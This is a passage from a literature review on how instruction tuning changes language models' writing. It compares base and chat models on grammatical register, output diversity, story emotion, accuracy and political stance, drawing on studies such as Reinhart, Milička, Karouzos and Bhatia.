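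Reinhart and colleagues describe the style that tuning produces as noun-heavy and dense with information. This description fits GPT-4o well. It fits Llama's chat version only partly, because that model uses more contractions than the human writers and slightly more first-person pronouns, both of which count as involved on Biber's first dimension. Much of the change in Llama is on the third dimension, explicit reference, where nominalizations and phrasal coordination raise the score and adverbs lower it. Adverbs fell from 102 percent of the human rate in the 70B base model to 75 percent in its chat version.

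The 70B base model's average was closer to the human one on 32 of the 51 features that mattered most for telling the sources apart, but the chat version's was closer on 17, and the two tied on the other two. Predicative adjectives (as in "the horse is big"), for example, occur at 154 percent of the human rate in the base model and 131 percent in the chat version. A smaller number of very large differences sets the chat version apart.

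The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the source of a text from its Biber features alone. With seven possible sources, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. It mostly confused the two sizes of the same model, so size seems to matter little for grammar. It mistook only 4.2 percent of machine texts for human ones. Random forests that only had to tell human text from one particular model's were typically 93 to 98 percent accurate, with the base models at the lower end. A simpler classifier, which only adds up a weighted score for each feature, was about as accurate on the chat models but only about 75 percent accurate on the base models.

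The gap in accuracy between the two classifiers qualifies the idea that base models write like people. Base models use individual features at nearly human rates, but the random forest can also use combinations of features, and these distinguished base-model text from human text. Perhaps base models mix features that rarely occur together in one human text, though the accuracy figures alone don't show which features.

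Another limit is that the researchers kept a text only if all six models produced at least 100 words for it. This left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts, and 9,615 of a second set of 12,000 from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. According to Reinhart (2025), in *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, models sometimes refused when a text was violent or sexually explicit, and other outputs were very short. Excluding these texts keeps the comparison fair, since every model is judged on the same material, but it also removes some of the effect of safety training. When a model apologizes instead of continuing a thriller, the change in register and content is about as large as tuning can cause, and the published rates leave such cases out.

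These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that only 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in a chat model's answers fell outside the base model's top three predictions. A small share of shifted tokens can change the register because grammatical features are rare. Llama's chat version uses about three more participial clauses and about nine more nominalizations per 1,000 words than its base version, and a dozen changed choices would be enough to produce both differences. Some of those choices might not count as shifted. If the base model ranks a comma and an "-ing" verb second and the chat model ranks them first, the position is classed as marginal rather than shifted, but over a whole page such changes alter the grammar.

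*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds a similar style when people write with a model's help. Essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31 to 56 percent and adjectives rose by 40 to 87 percent. People revising essays changed most word classes by less than 5 percent. The comparison did not include a base model, so it is better evidence of what the style is like than of where it comes from.

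### A benchmark for English and Czech

Milička and colleagues tried matched continuations on 16 models and in two languages. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the texts they used. The English half starts from 500 samples of British writing from many genres, and the Czech half from 676 samples. The models were these:

- two base models, OpenAI's davinci-002 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters;
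- the chat version of the same Llama model;
- GPT-3.5 Turbo in two forms, along with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5;
- three Claude models, three Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3.

Instead of single features, Milička and colleagues compared dimension scores. For each dimension d, the benchmark is

b_d = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE_d.

The denominator is a standard error calculated from the differences between the first and second parts of the human texts. People drift too: on average, the second parts of the English texts scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first parts, which is a move toward informational writing. Dividing by SE_d is meant to put stable and unstable dimensions on the same footing. A single score for each model then combines the dimensions:

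B = √(b₁² + b₂² + …).

In English, most models moved the texts toward informational production on the first dimension, explicit reference on the third and non-abstract information on the fifth. Shifts were largest and most consistent on the third dimension, which fits the extra nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues counted. Narrative style and elaboration under real-time conditions (the sixth dimension) hardly changed. In one memoir, the author looks back on how she used the word "hope". Llama's base model continued the text in the same halting, conversational style, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that was "brave, grounding, life-giving".

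Llama 3.1's base version had the best overall score. Its average distance from the human continuations was about the same as the usual difference between two parts of a human text. The older davinci-002 also did well, particularly on explicit reference, where most of the other models did badly. Milička and colleagues note that it predates the practice of training models on the output of other models. It may therefore show how a base model writes when its training data contains no chat-model prose, whereas nobody can guarantee that Llama's training data contains none.

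A small shift can produce a large score, because b_d divides the shift by the standard error, which is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. The same shift therefore scores higher on a larger corpus. If a model shifts a dimension by a tenth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice, b_d would be about 0.1 × √500 = 2.2 with 500 texts and about 7.1 with 5,000. The benchmark can rank models on the same corpus, but a score of 20 or 40 is not an effect size. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation instead would give one.

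This also affects the comparison between languages. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, and even the worst models in English barely exceeded that. But the Czech scores draw on more texts and combine eight dimensions, while the English scores combine six. Even if every standardized shift were the same in both languages, the Czech total would be about a third higher (√(676/500) × √(8/6) ≈ 1.34). The gap between the best models is much larger than that, so the conclusion that models imitate Czech less well probably holds.

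The Czech results can't show whether tuning is responsible, because no base model wrote usable Czech. Both versions of Llama failed, and davinci-002 produced something close to nonsense poetry. The chat models tended to shift in the same directions, including toward more factual writing with less direct address to the reader.

Even the English comparison of base and chat models includes only one model, Llama 3.1, in both versions. Davinci-002 has no chat counterpart in the set. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* also compares the GPT-3.5 Turbo chat model with a version that completes text without a system prompt. The paper sometimes calls this version a base model but states that it is instruction-tuned too, so the comparison is between two tuned models.

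That pair nevertheless shows the clearest genre effect. On the first two dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction (humor, mysteries, romances and general fiction), while press reports and academic texts changed little. Fiction normally lies at the opposite end from informational prose, and according to Milička and colleagues it became "even more skewed". This seems more like an exaggeration of fiction than a merging of genres, although a tuned style that fits articles and distorts stories can at first look like narrowing.

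Llama's chat version comes closer to a literal collapse. On some texts it failed completely, and its continuations crowded together at about −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, whatever the original had been like. Average academic prose scores around −15 on Biber's first dimension, so −30 is an extreme value even for dense writing. These failures also complicate the average. Part of the distance between Llama's two versions may come from a limited number of continuations that broke down, possibly because the prompt demanded at least five thousand words, and not from a slight change in every text. (Prompts matter in other ways too: with ChatGPT's long original system prompt, GPT-3.5's style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own with a short prompt.)

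### Asking for a register instead of showing it

In a matched continuation, the model gets 500 words in the right register before it writes anything. Nieth and colleagues object that this mostly tests what the model learned in pretraining, since the model only has to continue a pattern. They wanted to know whether a model can work out the register from a description of the situation. For fiction, for instance, they tell the model that it is a member of an online creative writing forum, give it another member's story idea and ask for the opening of a story.

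They tested five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news. The seven models were all open chat models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families plus the Swiss model Apertus. For each register, the researchers compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones, all about 400 tokens long, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation needs a measure of similarity, k, which is 1 for two texts with identical Biber features and falls toward 0 as they diverge:

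MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model).

If the models' texts are spread over the features exactly as the human texts are, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the models' texts cluster in a small part of the feature range, they resemble one another more than they resemble human texts, and the result rises. The measure can therefore detect a loss of variety, which a comparison of average feature values can't. Its expected value also doesn't grow with the number of texts, unlike the Czech and English benchmark scores.

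Two samples of human texts almost never differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, and conversation was the hardest to match. The models' conversations were less involved than real ones. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, although it brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the human texts in fiction and news.

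On some individual features, the registers do seem to converge. The models used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, fiction and how-to articles, but less often in academic writing, where human authors use a lot of them. Nearly all the models also made academic texts more narrative than human authors do, while some made fiction less narrative. A constant shift toward formality would have moved every register in the same direction. That pattern did appear in nominalizations and present participial clauses, which all the models used more often than people did in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in fiction.

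Nieth and colleagues measured variety within each register by adding up the variances of all 67 features. The models' texts tended to vary less than human ones in four of the five registers, though two models matched human variety in academic writing. In conversation, the models varied more than people did, so even narrowing within registers isn't universal.

Nieth and colleagues left out base models because such models do not reliably follow instructions, so none of these results can be attributed to tuning. They note that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, came closer to human text in four registers than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison is only a reason to investigate further.

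Continuations can be used to test base models, but the prompt reveals the register. Descriptions test which register a model chooses, but they can't be used with base models. A prompt with a few sample exchanges, like the one Lin and colleagues used to make base models answer questions, might avoid both problems, although the model might copy the style of the samples.

### Variety in news prose

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, looked for narrowing within a single register. They took the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles, gave models the headline and the first three words, and compared the results with the originals. Instead of Biber features they used the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar that labels every construction in a sentence and assigns each word a detailed grammatical type. They then measured variety with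 the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i. A writer who used only two constructions, each half of the time, would score 0.69. With a split of 90 to 10, the score would drop to 0.33. Ecologists use the same formula for the variety of species in a habitat.

The journalists used the most varied constructions, and their variety hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 base models came next, and the 2025 chat models were the least varied. But the 2023 base models used more varied types of word than the journalists did, so the chat models' loss of variety in types of word partly reverses an excess.

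The differences in sentence length are easier to picture:

| Source | Average sentence, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 22 | 32–33% |
| Base models of 2023 | 18–19 | 35–39% |
| Chat models of 2025 | 26–30 | 1–4% |

About a third of the newspaper's sentences were short, while the chat models wrote almost no short sentences. The grammar program also analyzed the models' long sentences more easily than the journalists' shorter ones, which suggests that the models build their sentences in regular ways.

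Tuning is only one of the possible causes. The base models (early Llama models, Falcon and Mistral) were a generation older than the chat models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o), and the two groups wrote about different news. The base models continued from the headline and opening words, while the chat models were told to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of several sentences, which could easily discourage fragments and one-line openings. The closest comparison is between the two Mistral models, both with 7 billion parameters. Short sentences fell from 38 percent in the older base model to 4 percent in the newer chat model, but the version and the prompt also differed between them.

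Gude and colleagues offer another explanation, more about content. The newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid stating things that might be false. GPT-4o, unlike the others, also rarely quoted anyone. Text with few quotations contains fewer instances of "said" and the clause that follows it, and leaving out names reduces the number of proper nouns. If this is right, the models lost some grammatical variety because they left out this content.

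### Adapting to the other speaker

People also adjust their language to the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. For example, a speaker tends to use shorter sentences and more pronouns when their partner does. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, EACL 2026) measured convergence in eight pairs of base and chat models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Llama 3, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

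They took written dialogues for language learners, film dialogues and radio interviews, and had the models replace one of the speakers from the sixth turn onward. Base and chat models alike received an instruction to continue the conversation, which removes one of the main problems in the other comparisons. The researchers then compared each reply with the partner's previous turn. For the length of the turns and for nine classes of function words, they used the formula

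similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the values for the two turns. If one speaker uses 12 words and the other replies with 8, the similarity in length is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. They also checked how many words in the reply were new and how many proper nouns it repeated.

The chat models generally adapted less than their base versions. The exception was proper nouns, which they repeated more often than people did. The weaker adaptation is roughly what one would expect if tuning gives a model fixed habits. Gemma's largest chat model, for example, used conjunctions more often than either the human speakers or its base version, so its replies matched the partner's less well. In one exchange, the base model answered "Thank you", while the chat version wrote "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?"

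The chat models adapted less than the base models but were often closer to human behavior, because the base models often matched their partner more closely than a real speaker would. Llama's chat models were close to the human level on most classes of function words, while Gemma's fell below it on several. Some of the base models' apparent adaptation was also an artifact. Only 27 percent of the turns in one collection contained a quantifier such as "some" or "many", so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will match most turns without adapting.

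The excess in the base models also matters for the continuation experiments. A base model's tendency to keep up the pattern in its prompt helps it continue an essay by a single author, who also keeps to one style, but is a fault in a conversation, where two people should sound different. Llama's good scores in the continuation tests may therefore come partly from copying, and they don't establish that a base model has a better command of registers in general.

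### One style or several house styles

If tuning reduced all registers to one, chat models from different companies should sound alike, and to some extent they do. Across companies, they often use participial clauses and nominalizations. They also use the phrase "a testament to", which is rare or absent in the output of the base models that Milička and colleagues tested. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on the chat models' continuations and found that they recognized scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, whose text was not in their training data, somewhat better than chance, while classifiers trained on the base models' continuations did not.

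Yet the models are also easy to tell apart. GPT-4o joins clauses with "and" at 59 percent of the human rate, while Llama's 70B chat version does so at 127 percent. The Llama base model is at 116 percent, so Llama's high rate seems to come mostly from pretraining. In the tests by Nieth and colleagues, models from the same family resembled each other even when their sizes were very different. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that when six models imitated review writers, each model's reviews formed their own cluster when plotted by style, although some models covered a wider range than others. "One register" is therefore too strong. The evidence suggests instead that each family of chat models has a narrower range than human writers in most registers, and that these ranges overlap in a few features, such as a high rate of nominalizations.

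How much of this comes from tuning depends on the small set of models for which both versions are public:

| Work | Models with both versions | Kind of writing | Same prompt for base and chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | Six kinds of English text | No |
| Milička and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (405B) | English, many genres | No |
| Blevins and colleagues | Gemma 3 (four sizes), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (four sizes) | English dialogue | Yes |
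| Gude and colleagues | None | News openings | No |
| Nieth and colleagues | None (chat models only) | Five registers | Does not apply |

All the matched pairs come from two companies, Meta and Google, and the newest date from 2025. OpenAI withdrew davinci-002, its only base model in these comparisons, in early 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release base versions of their leading closed models, so outside researchers can measure how far the writing of Claude, Gemini and the current GPT models is from human writing, but not how much of that distance existed before tuning.

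## The view that tuning changes content as well as wording

Grammar counts can't show whether a chat model gives more correct answers than its base model, comes up with fewer ideas or takes different positions. Researchers test for these differences by marking answers right or wrong, comparing many answers to the same prompt, or classifying the position each answer takes. By these tests, tuning changes content, sometimes a great deal. The results are clearest for accuracy and for positions on disputed questions. Results for the variety of ideas depend more on how researchers measure it.

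### Learning the format and learning the task

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* separates format from ability by sorting a model's mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. Every training answer had the same layout, with sub-questions and their answers followed by a marker and the final number. GPT-4o then checked each wrong answer from the models for errors in layout, reasoning and arithmetic. Layout errors leveled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

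Overall accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, every doubling of the examples would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The curve fitted Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on mathematics, code and questions that take several steps, and fitted less neatly on instruction following. (It can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy stops at 100 percent.)

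The researchers also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples of good assistant answers with 1,000 examples of the task itself. They tuned a separate copy of Llama-3 8B on each set, tested both copies, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer to each question:

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA examples | Accuracy after task examples | GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy | GPT-4o chose the task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
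| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The mathematics row raises a problem for the evidence behind the style view. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the copy that answered correctly a third as often as the other, apparently because that copy wrote like a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues relied on similar judgments, although mostly for everyday questions with no single correct answer.

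Tuning can raise a model's accuracy without giving it a new ability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters answer each GSM8K problem 16 times. The base model's first answer was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a chat model trained to reason. But the base model gave at least one correct answer to 95 percent of the problems, and none of the tuned models did better than 97 percent. On geometry problems, first-answer accuracy rose from about 21 to 51 percent, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose only from 50 to 60 percent. Tuning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. For someone who reads only one answer, that is still a change in content. The change also goes deeper than the network's last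 matrix, since Chen and colleagues' correction to that matrix closed only part of the gap on GSM8K.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also tests models on facts that the base model could not have known. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends, and wrote questions that required using each event to find another fact. For example, Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and the question asked for the singer's father without naming her. With the event stated in the prompt, the base model answered 34 percent of the questions correctly. A copy tuned on LIMA's examples answered 48 percent, and a copy tuned on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71 percent. Learning to behave like an assistant seems to account for less than half of the improvement. The rest came from practice at combining facts,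 even though the practice questions contained none of the new ones. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning on one task at a time, so they are weak evidence about preference training or the mixtures that companies use.

### Sixteen answers to one prompt

A model that answers more reliably may also have fewer different things to say, and this is the main subject of the work by Karouzos and colleagues. Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training, so the researchers could compare 13 versions:

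- the base model;
- three stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers;
- three stages of Instruct, which answers directly;
- six versions called RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, short stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers.

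They measured semantic diversity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists (although wording and topic also affect them). For the embeddings e₁ to e₁₆ of the 16 answers,

semantic diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs.

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so 16 identical answers would score 0. Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words and short word sequences in the answers, divided by the number expected in text of that length.

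Averaged over the 15 tasks, semantic diversity changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Versions | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct, whose examples came from more sources, lost less at that stage but more in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think model and so partly reversed an earlier loss.

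The contrast between wording and content is largest in stories. From the base model to the final Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of distinct texts in a set of 16 stories also fell, from 6.9 to 2.6. By these measures, the tuned model varies its wording more but tells much the same story each time. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, still preferred the Think model's individual stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time.

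Part of the lexical increase may reflect less repetition. A base model that keeps repeating a phrase produces few distinct word sequences, however much its stories differ from one another. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the base model's lexical score to 0.36, still far below 0.80. Think's lexical diversity rose in only 10 of the 15 tasks. In the other five, including GSM8K and a set of algebra problems, it fell along with semantic diversity.

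Karouzos and colleagues then made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, to test whether this step itself had reduced variety. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and their figures support this for most tasks. But in all three summarization tasks, the final model's semantic diversity rose considerably, for example from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may come mostly from bad summaries.

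### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model's 16 answers to a mathematics problem can differ because it solves the problem in several ways or because it makes several kinds of mistake. Tuning is meant to remove mistakes, and this alone can reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers (Dₐ) and once for only the correct ones (D_c). If D_c also falls after tuning, the correct answers have become more alike.

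On GSM8K, total diversity (Dₐ) fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Diversity among correct answers (D_c) fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so about 70 percent of the loss remains when incorrect answers are excluded.

The share varies widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83 percent for IFEval, a test of simple instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and less than 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test. The averages they publish for the final Think model give higher values, around 95 percent for IFEval, 70 percent for mathematics and 65 percent for MBPP. The tasks rank the same either way, but the exact shares are uncertain. Selection also affects the comparison between the base and tuned models. A question counts toward D_c only if the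 model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's figure comes from an easier set of questions than the tuned model's.

The lost variety limits the benefit of a common way to improve accuracy, which is to generate many answers and take the most frequent one. This method raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's answers were nearly all the same (and nearly all correct). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it made most of the models less accurate, since it selects the misconception if a model usually repeats it.

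This method requires an answer key, so it can't be applied to stories or moral questions, where a loss of ideas would matter most. For those tasks, researchers have to compare the models with human writers.

### What changes in a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared matched continuations of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo write the rest. The versions were the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

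They measured three things. For themes, they computed an embedding for every sentence and the distance from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these steps by their mean. A story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another scores high, and a story that moves on by the same amount in every sentence scores low. For emotions, a classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers grouped into families. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content, and calculated how much these varied from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were these:

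| Measure | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

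The final model's stories moved slightly further from one sentence to the next, on average, than the human writers' (1.167 against 1.133), but at a steadier pace. The emotional change is easier to recognize as a change in content, because taking out the moments when someone gets angry or finds something out changes what happens in the scene.

The base model is a poor starting point for some of these comparisons. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human stories, and a longer sentence is more likely to express an emotion. The base model was also given only the story, while the tuned models were instructed to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction, the variation in its style on *New Yorker* stories dropped from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level (on a slightly different set of stories). Much of the apparent effect of supervised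 fine-tuning on style could therefore come from the prompt. The thematic measure, however, hardly depended on the prompt. The three tuned versions also all had the same instructions, and sentences expressing surprise or curiosity fell by half between the first and the last.

"Flattening" only partly describes how tuning changed the emotions. By Li and colleagues' own figures, the final model was farther from human writers than the base model only on neutral sentences, although they write that this was true of all three emotional measures. The base model wrote far more sentences of conflict and surprise than humans did, while the final model wrote fewer than humans, but by a smaller margin. Sadness and fear each rose from about 2 percent of sentences to between 10 and 11 percent, slightly above the human level. In three other model families, the chat version also had fewer sentences of conflict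 or surprise than the base version. But Qwen 2.5's chat version, at 39 percent for the two combined, was close to the human figure of about 41 percent.

The comparison between the three sources is stronger evidence than most of the register studies' findings that different kinds of writing become more alike. Depending on the source, conflict and surprise together made up 23 to 41 percent of sentences in the human stories, 33 to 79 percent in the base model's continuations, and 17 to 21 percent in the final model's. The final model's stories also differed far less in style across the three sources. Simpler counts, such as the rates of commas and function words, varied less between the final model's stories than between human ones. Nobody has yet tested whether readers notice any of this.

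### Which side the model takes

Stances are easier to identify as content than themes or emotions, because a model that opposes a policy says something different from one that supports it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models through training. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change, and collected five answers to each question at regular intervals. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

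For each topic, they averaged these probabilities over all questions and answers. The drift in a stance s is the change in its average between two points in training:

drift(s) = average probability of s at the end − average probability of s at the start.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly moved the models' stances toward those in the training data. When the researchers trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. Of the relevant answers in WildChat, 72 percent were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67 percent of the relevant answers were supportive, and training on it raised support by 15 points while the neutral share barely changed. The creators of both collections wanted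 to teach models to follow instructions, not to have opinions on immigration.

Preference training on two widely used collections changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues say that it caused little or no drift, which fairly describes most of their results. On climate change, however, SimPO (a method related to DPO) raised the supportive share by 27 points and RLHF raised it by 20. Both increases were larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

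They suspected that the data caused the small changes. In the two collections, the chosen and rejected answers to a question usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so a model can't learn from them which stance to prefer. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answer as better in one experiment and the opposing answer as better in another.

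With these pairs, DPO could change stances substantially. It raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. When the opposing answers were marked as better, the model moved toward opposition, but this did not become its main stance. SimPO had a smaller effect. RLHF had almost none, probably because of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a weaker penalty, RLHF changed the stances more.

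This experiment helps explain why preference training can look superficial. If annotators mostly choose between two wordings of the same view, the training will mostly change wording, but the same algorithm can change opinions when the pairs differ in opinion. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini models that found a similar pattern for safety, with supervised fine-tuning producing most of the effect.

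### Several answers in one

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is the main challenge to the claim that tuning reduces the content of a model's output. The paper accepts that a chat model's answers resemble one another more than a base model's do, but argues that each answer contains more information.

Suppose a base model answers the question about running five times. One answer is yes, one is no, one recommends soft ground, one mentions heart conditions and one is a block of computer code. A chat model might give nearly the same answer all five times, but that answer could include every useful point and leave out the code. A measure of variety between answers would show a large loss, although a reader would lose nothing of value. Lake and colleagues call the base model's kind of variety distributional pluralism, because it appears only across many samples.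 Overton pluralism means that a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

Lake and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and its chat version with 434 questions on disputed matters and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to manage one's time better. On the disputed questions, the average answer grew from 37 words in the base model to 412 in the chat version. The overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question (the share of their combined word stems that appear in both) rose from 0.17 to 0.36. GPT-4 then judged how much of the information in each base answer also appeared in the chat model's answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that had a lot of information missing from the chat model's answer were mostly unhelpful, so they concluded that tuning had discarded little of value.

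Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. They count this as a gain in pluralism, but it is also a change in content, similar to the rise in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues found with WildChat.

Their next experiment was meant to show that the base model could already produce the chat model's answers. They gave the base model a prompt containing sample answers from the chat model and a summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked, then kept whichever of five attempts was closest to that answer. On the open-ended requests, the overlap with the chat model's answer was 0.33, about the same as between two of the chat model's own answers (0.34). On the disputed questions, it was 0.31, compared with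 0.36 between the chat model's own answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summary supplied the content. The experiment shows that a base model can write like the chat model once it has the content, but not that it would produce that content unprompted.

The argument about missing information also has a weakness, because GPT-4 decided which base answers were helpful and may have marked down answers with unusual opinions just for being short or blunt. Lake and colleagues also tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

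Several answers can be combined into one when they give advice, but a single story can't contain the plots of five others, so combining answers is a poor explanation for the drop in the variety of stories. Karouzos and colleagues reply to Lake and colleagues that quality control and real narrowing both occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

### Where the measure decides

Two of these changes in content are well established. Tuned models answer checkable questions correctly more often, and the stances they express depend on the data used to tune them. Neither finding relies on a measure of text similarity. It is less clear whether the gains in accuracy count as a new ability, and the answer depends on whether models are judged on a single attempt or on the best of 16.

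The loss of ideas depends much more on the measure. On the questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's semantic diversity fell by 78 percent. They also used a classifier that estimates whether the sentences in one answer contradict those in another. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did, despite the drop in semantic diversity. The classifier is crude, since it only compares sentences in the same position in each answer and can't distinguish a range of opinions from inconsistency. Sorting each of the 16 answers by stance, as Lake and colleagues did with five answers from Llama 2, would test more directly which views disappear.

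## The view that the prompt and situation set the register

On this view, a chat model writes like an assistant largely because people address it as one. It differs from its base model in its training, but it usually also receives a different prompt. In register theory, the prompt matters because it sets the situation, which shapes the grammar. Someone answering a stranger's question can't gauge what the reader knows, so explicit nouns, clear links between sentences and numbered steps are all suitable. A librarian who answers questions by email probably writes more like ChatGPT at work than at home.

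Software sets up the situation before the user types anything. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In a system prompt placed before the conversation, the developer often tells the model that it is an assistant. Even a request for a poem therefore appears in the model's input as a user's request to an assistant.

If this view is right, a new prompt should change a model's style without any change to its weights. A base model should also write like an assistant when the prompt gives it that role, as base models did when given URIAL's sample exchanges.

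### Context shift

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, makes the boldest case for something like this view. Mahapatra counted 24 text patterns, including headers, semicolons and "delve into", in the output of 17 models. Thirteen were existing models, and Mahapatra trained the other four to test a remedy. Each model wrote 1,000 texts. The amplification ratio compares a pattern's rate in those texts with its rate in a large collection of training text:

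ratio = rate in the model's output / rate in the training text.

A ratio of 100 percent means no change. Averaged over the 13 existing models, the ratio was 16,853 percent for headers, 5,048 percent for "in conclusion" and 3 percent for semicolons.

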